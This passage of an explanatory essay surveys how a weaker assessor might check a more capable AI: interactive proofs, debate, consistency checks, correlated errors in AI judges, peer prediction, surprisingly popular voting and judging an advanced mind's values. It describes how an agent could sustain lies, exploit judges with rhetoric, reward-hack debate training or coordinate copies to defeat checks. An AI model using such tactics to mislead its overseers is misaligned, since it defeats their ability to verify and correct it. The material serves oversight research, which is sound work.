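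1. The assessor asks for a formula that gives the part of the total belonging to each x. The true formula is 5x + 2, which gives 2 and 7. The agent can't send that, because 2 and 7 don't make 11. It sends 7x + 2, which gives 2 and 9.
2. The assessor picks a random whole number between 0 and 999, say 40, and puts it in place of x. The agent now has to defend the figure 282, when the true one is 202.
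3. The assessor asks how the 282 divides between y = 0 and y = 1. The true formula, 122y + 40, would add up to 202, so the agent has to invent another. It sends 202y + 40, which gives 40 and 242.
4. The assessor picks a random y, say 7. The agent's formula gives 1,454. The assessor works out the original expression at x = 40 and y = 7, gets 894, and has caught the agent.

Each false formula here is a straight line that crosses the true line at one point at most, so the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting away with its lie in any round. Otherwise it has to support the lie with a new one. The method saves no work with only two variables, but with a hundred, the assessor needs only a hundred rounds instead of adding about 10³⁰ values. The assessor can make the agent's chance of success as small as they like by drawing from a larger range of numbers.

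In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved which claims an assessor can check by questioning an agent of unlimited ability, if the assessor can toss coins but do only a modest amount of work. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that these are exactly the claims a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. ("Modest" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) They include claims that one player can force a win in chess-like games with a limit on the number of moves, which are hopeless to check by listing every reply (see Section 3).

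The theorem applies only to claims precise enough to turn into arithmetic, and nobody knows how to turn "things are going very well" into arithmetic. The assessor must also ask questions the agent cannot foresee. An agent that knew x would be 40 could have sent a formula that was false in general but correct at 40, and nothing afterwards would have exposed it. The assessor also has to wait for each answer before asking the next question, so with one exchange every few years a hundred-round proof would take centuries. Cryptographers can let the agent send the whole proof at once by replacing the assessor's coin tosses with a function whose output is hard to steer, but the assessor is then relying on a guess about how much computing the agent can do.

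### Debate as a game

Debate is an attempt to get some of the same power for questions in ordinary language. Two capable agents argue opposite sides before a less capable assessor, who decides the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train and supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The agents take turns making short statements, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

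Suppose Alice states the total of a ledger with a million entries, Bob says she is wrong, and the judge has time to look up only one entry. Alice must give separate totals for the first and second halves. If her grand total is false, at least one of those is false too, and Bob, who knows which, points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits they are arguing over a single entry, and the judge settles the dispute by looking it up.

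In theory, debate can settle every question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly, even when the judge does only modest work. Interactive proofs reach the same class, but debate does not need random questions because the opponent chooses what the judge examines. The 2018 paper tested the idea only on images of handwritten digits. A weak image classifier that saw six pixels of each image identified 59% of the digits when the pixels were random and 89% when two competing debaters chose them.

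Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original debate framework could require the honest debater to carry out an exponential number of steps, which no real system could manage. They designed versions in which the honest debater needs only a modest number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

### When neither side can find the mistake

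Bob wins the ledger debate because he can add up each half himself. A clever opponent can choose an argument whose parts Bob cannot check on his own.

Beth Barnes gave an example in 2020 that uses prime numbers. Imagine that nobody has factored the 250-digit number from Section 3 yet, and Alice says it is prime. She divides all the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. Bob knows that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But he can't tell which range holds the factor, and Alice needn't know either. If he challenges a claim at random, he will pick a true one 99.9% of the time and look like the liar.

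Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument. With primes the judge could run the quick test too, but most subjects have no such test. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument in which Bob fails to find a flaw, because a long, sound argument would look the same.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three authors as the 2023 paper, offers a reply. Instead of having to name the false step, Bob gives every step a probability of being true. Alice may then dispute one of his figures, and the debate moves to that step. Suppose one of her thousand steps is false, and she doesn't know which. If Bob gives each step 99.9%, his figures are right on average, and there is none that Alice can gain by disputing. But her argument needs every step to be true, and if the steps were independent, the chance of that would be only 37%. Bob can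 therefore resist her conclusion without knowing where the mistake is.

The guarantee assumes that Bob has computing power comparable to Alice's and that the judge is reliable on the small questions at the end. It also assumes stability, which means roughly that a true claim must have some argument whose conclusion would survive small errors in Bob's probabilities. A thousand-step proof that fails if any step is slightly doubtful doesn't meet this condition, even when every step is true, but a conclusion that rests on many separate lines of evidence may. How many of the claims people care about have stable arguments is an open question. It matters because Bob's slight doubts would defeat a true claim that lacked one.

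### Debates before human judges

None of this theory describes how people behave when they judge a debate. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In most versions, experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the debaters could quote but the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But when the judge could see everything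 the debaters could see, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gain in Khan's experiment probably came from the quotations, which showed the judges parts of the story.

Consultancy has done badly throughout. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in early trials with human experts, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in a 2024 comparison of models of different strengths, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

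Two recent studies measured what human judges believed before and after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with 507 participants across five experiments.

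| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The average result for consultancy doesn't show that it made some judges less accurate. In the COVID-19 experiment, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against what they already thought. A message from the distant mind is also a consultancy if nobody answers it, so it could mislead the people at home in the same way.

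The improvement in the second experiment is large but starts from a low base. Carro's team arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic, and 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related statements the debate did not cover, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0 in their own test, so it is no evidence of a real effect. Combining several judges by weighted voting did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

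A debater's style can also sway the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to include a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the guilty party. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a clear effect, and the researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary tricks may have less effect.

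Speaking order mattered more than any of this. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, on average little better than guessing. The cases were hard because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers of the story had most often accused. Judges who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited motive, opportunity or other things. Attending to physical evidence may help, or better judges may simply be more likely to do it. An assessor can at least run each debate in both orders, with different judges, and see whether the verdict changes.

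### Debates before model judges

When AI systems judge debates, the results depend on which systems are used. Carro's team used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and a range of weaker models as judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though a drop of that size could be chance. In panels of identical models, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

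Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. Judges could see the whole problem. In the consultancy version, one model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. Neither model had to argue against its own assessment of the solution, which made consultancy a fairer baseline than the usual one. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge scores badly by approving everything.

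| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

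In the three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. If the critic said a program failed on a particular input, the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings, and the successful pairings also happened to be the most capable ones.

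A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. A preliminary trial found that letting the judge question the debaters had no significant effect on accuracy either. The two-ball test relies entirely on the assessor's questions, but the colour-blind assessor knows the right answer to each question before asking it. A judge who asks a debater to clarify a point usually doesn't know the answer, and so hears more advocacy from somebody who is good at it.

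If debates reward rhetoric, training AI systems to win them could produce better rhetoric. Wen's experiment raised the same worry about training for approval. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained models on the verdicts of an AI judge. Models trained through debate took longer to reach their best accuracy but kept it as training continued. The absolute effect was small. Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

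In experiments like these, the researchers knew the right answers, and the debaters were at most somewhat better than the judges. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the gap in capability between the supervised system and its supervisor grew. The distant mind is much further ahead than that, and no equal is available to argue against it. One of Elasky's conditions offers a way round this because it requires only that the critic be better than the judge at spotting errors. The people at home might find or build such a critic long before they could build a rival to the mind. Nobody has yet shown that this would be enough, since the critic and the proposer were the same model in all five pairings, and so the critic was never the weaker of the two.

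## Comparing answers for consistency and agreement

An assessor who has no rival or critic to challenge an agent can still compare the agent's answers with one another. Suppose the distant mind gives a 60% chance of drought next year and, in the same message, a 60% chance of no drought. The figures add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong. The assessor can see this without knowing anything about the climate, but can't tell which figure is wrong or what the right one is.

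### What a contradiction shows

An agent that acted on both figures would pay 60 coins for a ticket worth 100 if there is a drought, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if there isn't. It would spend 120 coins and get back 100 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when they break the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) applies this result to testing AI systems and concludes that if nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent's answers, no other test of those answers can show that they are incoherent.

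Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking for contradictions as a way to test systems that surpass their testers. They looked for questions whose right answers must be related, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

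The first tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move it had recommended. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Looking for bad cases deliberately, instead of picking positions at random, found up to nine times more large failures.

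Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models for forecasts. These are the proportions of tests in which the answers clashed badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sporting record never get worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
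| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Another model judged whether cases involved human rights violations. When the researchers reworded the fact it had weighed most heavily in each case, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed.

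Those models are now old, and newer ones pass the easier checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them. One requires, for example, that a model give Bitcoin no more chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) still found frequent contradictions in forecasts from GPT-5.1, even though the model could search the news.

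### Consistent and wrong

If a surveyor's tape has stretched by 5%, the distances measured with it will be consistent with each other but too short. Similarly, an agent's answers can be consistent but wrong if they all rest on one mistaken belief.

An agent can also be consistent without knowing anything. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the paper's ten checks, including those for opposites and rewording. The forecaster fails others, such as the check that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Multiplying the forecaster's answers gives 25%, but the forecaster puts the chance of both happening at 50%.

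Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Part of this correlation arises because more capable models do better at both. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, neither its accuracy nor its results on other consistency checks reliably improved.

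Yuan and colleagues had more success. For each question, they generated several related ones and collected GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for all of them. They then trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A language model with no special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Contradictions showed that something was wrong with the forecasts, but much of the improvement came from giving the trained model the reasoning behind them.

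Consistency is also weak evidence of honesty in a very capable agent. Detectives question suspects separately because a false story is harder to keep straight than a true one, but this difficulty shrinks as the liar becomes more capable. The distant mind can presumably remember everything it has told people at home and check each new message against it. An honest agent may even contradict itself more often than a dishonest one, since it may change its forecasts when it learns something new. The assessor should therefore compare answers the agent gave when it had the same information. Coherence also places no limit on what the agent wants. Andrews warns that an agent can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while its beliefs and aims are both "terrible".

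### How much agreement adds

When several agents answer the same question, the assessor can compare their answers. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. A "yes" from one of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If their errors are independent, three yeses have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, and an assessor who began at even odds should be 99.9% confident that the answer is yes. If two of the agents are copies of the third, their answers add nothing, so the ratio is still 9 and the assessor should be only 90% confident.

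Usually the assessor doesn't know whether the agents are independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they act as copies. If the correct answer is yes, all three say yes with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9³, or about 0.78. If the correct answer is no, all three say yes with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³, or about 0.031. A unanimous yes is therefore about 25 times as likely when the correct answer is yes as when it is no.

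| Chance that the agents act as copies | Ratio if three agents all say yes | Ratio if ten agents all say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 3.5 billion |
| 1% | 367 | 354 |
| 10% | 68 | 40 |
| 30% | 25 | 17 |
| 100% | 9 | 9 |

A 1% chance of copying halves the value of agreement among three agents as evidence, and removes nearly all of it among ten. At a 1%, 10% or 30% chance of copying, ten yeses are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent agents would all say yes to a true claim only 35% of the time, because at least one would probably make a mistake, so unanimity among ten is a sign of copying.

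Agents that are not copies of each other can still answer as if they were, because they may have read the same books or trained on the same data, like the doctors in Section 2 whose second opinions came from the same rules. The assessor should ask how likely the agents would be to agree if they were all wrong.

Comparing the agents' reasons also helps. Suppose three engineers inspect a bridge. One reports faulty steel and sound foundations, another reports sound steel and faulty foundations, and the third finds nothing wrong. Two of the three think the bridge is unsafe, but two also think the steel is sound, and two think the foundations are sound. If each engineer is independently right about each part 90% of the time, and each fault had a 50% chance beforehand, each fault now has a 10% chance. The chance that the bridge has at least one fault is therefore 19%, even though most of the engineers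 think it is unsafe.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The calculation above assumes that each agent is right 90% of the time. An assessor can sometimes work out such figures from the agents' answers alone, without knowing which are right.

Suppose agents A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent and equally common whichever answer is true. An agent's edge is its accuracy minus its error rate, so an agent who is right 90% of the time has an edge of 0.8. For any two agents, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their edges.

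- A and B agree 74% of the time, so their edges multiply to 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.
- A and C agree 66% of the time, so theirs multiply to 0.32.
- B and C agree 62% of the time, so theirs multiply to 0.24.

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 gives the square of A's edge, 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. B is therefore right 80% of the time and C 70%. The assessor must assume that the agents are right more often than wrong, because agents who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just as often.

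In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which allows for agents that make one kind of mistake more often than another. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that used the method to label videos of people as bored, confused or engaged, sets out the steps. The assessor first estimates the right answers from the votes, then estimates each agent's error rates as if those answers were correct. The assessor then uses the error rates to weight the votes, estimates the answers again, and repeats the process until the results settle.

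This method fails when agents make the same errors. Suppose A and B are copies that are right 70% of the time, while C is independent and right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C 66% of the time. The same arithmetic gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 66%, so the assessor would rank the most accurate agent last.

The assessor can guard against this by including some questions with known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this, using 400 examples labelled by people to anchor the estimates for two AI classifiers. Known answers also show whether agents make the same mistakes, though only on questions people can already answer. The method also assumes that each question has one right answer. Where people can reasonably disagree, it treats those in the minority as incompetent,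 as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

AI models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. A model from Google and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although nobody had publicly said that the models were related.

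More capable models make more similar mistakes, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. Its measure accounts for accurate models agreeing more often simply because they are both right. Kim's team found the same trend. If this trend continues, agreement between models will be weaker evidence that they are right on the questions where people most need help.

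Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the Qwen model). Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. It was weaker, but still clear, after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

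Several studies from 2026 estimate how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Its 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

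Choosing judges from different families helps only a little. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, and that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point for training did not eliminate shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models, using a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair's texts had in common. The pairs that wrote most differently still failed together more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the pairs that wrote most alike.

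A panel may still be worth having, since *SynthAVE*'s panel did better than any of its members. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also supports choosing answers by consensus between models, and argues that success depends on their errors being uncorrelated. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but to use those answers the assessor would have had to know which model to believe each time.

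Asking one agent the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined results from 53 people who had each asked AI models difficult science questions 50 times. An older model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong.

### Paying people to predict one another

So far the agents have had no reason to care whether they agree. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. It is meant for cases where nobody can check the truth.

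Suppose a new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Diners enjoy their meal 80% of the time at a good restaurant and 20% of the time at a bad one. If Dora enjoyed hers, the restaurant is probably good, so the next diner, Eli, has a 68% chance of enjoying his. If she didn't, his chance is 32%. The organiser uses Dora's report to choose one of these forecasts, then reduces her fee by the squared difference between that forecast and Eli's report, which counts as 1 if he enjoyed his meal and 0 if he didn't.

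If Dora enjoyed her meal and expects Eli to be honest, she loses 0.22 on average by telling the truth and 0.35 by lying, so she does best by being honest. So does Eli, if somebody else's report determines his payment. But if all the diners agree to say "I enjoyed it" whatever happened, each loses only 0.10, so they do better by agreeing on a useless answer than by telling the truth.

Later versions use many questions and penalise anyone who always gives the same answer, but participants can still agree on some other pattern, as the greedy doctors in Section 2 could. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction to language models and scores a model by how much its answers help a weaker judge predict another model's answers. The paper presents the method as resistant to deception. But if two models make the same mistake, one model's wrong answer also helps the judge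 predict the other's, so a high score can reflect shared error rather than knowledge.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

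*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that most people in real crowds often say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, so a majority vote fails. Suppose 60% say yes and expect 78% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 40% say no, but many of them realise that others will make the obvious mistake, and they expect 66% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Only 60% said yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the "surprisingly popular" method correctly picks it.

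To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Everyone knows these two figures but is unsure which case they are in, so everyone predicts that the share saying yes will be somewhere between them. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is more popular than people predicted. If it is the capital, the actual share is 90%, which is above the average prediction, so "yes" is more popular than people predicted.

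The method can't help if nobody has evidence that points to the right answer, or if people badly misjudge what others will say. It also assumes that people report what they believe, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out. Suppose a tenth of the crowd know that the answer is no but want the method to pick "yes". They vote yes and predict that nobody else will. The share of yes votes rises to 70%, while the average prediction falls to about 67%. "Yes" is now surprisingly popular, so the method picks it instead of "no".

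Paying people for accurate predictions discourages this trick only if they value the payment more than the false verdict. Informed participants are most likely to coordinate when they want the same false answer and can either communicate or predict one another's choices. An assessor can make this harder by choosing participants with opposed interests and keeping them apart. Neither precaution would work on a thousand copies of the distant mind, because they would all want the same thing and each could predict what the others would say.

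## Judging a more capable mind's values

If an astronomer and a sceptic disagree about an eclipse, they can wait for the day and look up. But if the distant mind tells the people at home that they value friendship far too highly, they could wait forever without seeing anything that settled it. If they let their friendships fade, they might later be glad or sorry, but that would only show what they had come to value by then, not what they should value.

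Some disagreements about values are really about facts. If the agent says a law is unjust because it makes poor people poorer, an assessor can find out whether it does. The harder disagreements remain after both sides agree on the facts.

### The credentials problem

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath, a Princeton philosopher, how anyone could recognise a moral expert. She compared moral advice with weather forecasts. If a phone app predicts rain within half an hour, its owner can check by going outside. Customers can judge a cobbler by wearing the shoes, whatever the cobbler's theory of shoemaking. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about what is right, and it seems one can choose between them only by using one's own moral judgement.

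McGrath first made this argument in a 2008 paper, which Sherman examines in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014). McGrath accepted that moral experts may exist but argued that nobody can currently identify them, because there is no uncontroversial way to check who is right and long study has not brought philosophers into agreement.

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi called a version of this difficulty the credentials problem. Only people who already know the right answers to moral questions can tell whether a supposed expert's advice is right, and they don't need an expert. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still learn who has a good one by seeing who arrives, but someone with terrible moral judgement is likely to choose an adviser who shares it. Socrates made the same argument about doctors, and the reply was that patients can tell whether their fever went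 down. It is much less clear what result would show that an adviser's values are good.

The distant mind's qualifications wouldn't show the people at home whether its values were good, even though it would presumably meet Singer's five proposed conditions for moral expertise better than any professor. Singer's conditions are that experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that undergraduates who had paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet every condition still contradict one another.

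Many people also find it odd to adopt a moral view just because somebody else holds it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this reaction by comparing moral deference with deference to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than you are. If that is right, taking a far better judge's word on morality need not be odd. But the assessor would first need reason to believe that the agent was a better judge.

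### Evidence that doesn't need an agreed moral truth

One reply to the credentials problem is that people can judge moral advice by its effects on those who follow it. Suppose a woman advises dozens of neighbours about their family quarrels, and most of their lives soon go better, although nothing else important has changed. The best explanation may be that her advice was good. Her neighbours need some moral judgement to see that a reconciled family is better off than a feuding one, but much less than they would need to work out the advice themselves.

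Whether people's lives improve when they follow the distant mind's recommendations can be misleading evidence about its values, because doing the right thing sometimes makes a person's life worse. For example, someone who reports an employer's fraud may lose their job. The evidence also depends on a shared idea of what a better life looks like. If the distant mind recommends that people at home change that idea, they can't test the recommendation by seeing whether their lives improve, because they would first have to decide whether to judge improvement by the old idea or the new one.

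McGrath suggests looking at past disagreements. If you have often disagreed with a friend about moral questions, and have usually come round to the friend's view after more experience or thought, the friend is probably more likely than you to be right about your current disagreements. The strength of this evidence depends on why you came round. Suppose you eventually accept 60% of your friend's correct views and 15% of the mistaken ones. Coming round to a view then favours it by a likelihood ratio of 4. But if the friend is as persuasive as the agent in Section 5, who could convince people of almost anything, the ratio is close to 1. An assessor should therefore give most weight to changes of mind that the agent being assessed did nothing to bring about.

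An assessor can also look for faults in how somebody forms moral views. Sherman notes that McGrath later accepted that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgement over that of their opponents, because the profits of the slave trade had probably distorted the opponents' judgement. We know from many questions with checkable answers that financial interests do this. Sherman argues that one side in a moral dispute can claim an advantage under three conditions:

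1. Most people who have an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
2. Even those who lack it would probably have to admit this if they thought about it.
3. There is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

Willingness to reconsider is one of his examples. If people refuse to consider that they might be wrong, any mistakes they have made will almost certainly go uncorrected.

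Simple experiments can reveal some faults in moral judgment even if we don't know the correct verdicts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a study in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people about well-known moral cases, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The order of the cases influenced moral philosophers as much as anyone else. Since the order has no bearing on what is right, judges whose verdicts change with it must sometimes be wrong.

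The distant mind might pass every test of this kind. It might have no money at stake, consider every objection and give the same verdicts whatever order the questions come in. Passing would remove some reasons to distrust it. But a mind can reason without any recognised fault and still want something terrible, because it started with terrible values or acquired them later.

### Galaxy Joe

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined having to judge a far more capable version of himself. He was examining the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Idealisation is a process meant to make you a better judge of what to value, such as gaining information or reflecting for longer. On this view, the idealised self's attitudes make things valuable for you, rather than being attempts to discover an independent truth about value.

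Idealised selves are usually imagined as having full information. Carlsmith points out that nothing like a human brain could hold that much, so he imagines a version of himself, Galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe, who grew out of the ordinary Joe through cognitive enhancement, shows Joe his ideal world. It is full of complicated patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and seem, strangely, to flow. Joe has no concept of what the machines are computing or of the format they use. Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain the appeal, but he says warily that it is kind of like happiness and mentions an analogy with abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says that the closest short answer is "no".

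Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see for himself what is good about the puppies, and he begins to favour their world. Galaxy Joe tells him, very seriously, that choosing it would be a mistake of ridiculous severity.

Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Joe's brain is too limited to appreciate, much as a toddler can't appreciate a novel. Or Galaxy Joe's values may have gone wrong along the way, making him no better a guide to what Joe should want than a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

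Galaxy Joe would be sincere, confident and unable to explain himself whether he had reached an insight or been derailed. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore about 1, and Joe can't change it by establishing that Galaxy Joe is honest.

Joe already knows that he would agree with Galaxy Joe if he were fully informed, because Galaxy Joe is who he would become. He would agree even if the process of becoming informed had derailed his values, since he would then have the derailed values. That agreement can guide Joe only if he should trust the process, and he doesn't know whether he should.

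If Joe's values were written in his brain like a line of code, he could check whether the enhancements had changed it. Carlsmith doubts that people have values stored this way. Their desires, habits and principles conflict, and idealisation is supposed to resolve those conflicts, so they have no finished set of values to compare with the result. Someone who believes in moral facts that hold whatever anybody thinks can say what it would mean for Galaxy Joe to be right, but has no way to check whether he is.

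### Asking someone who knows both lives

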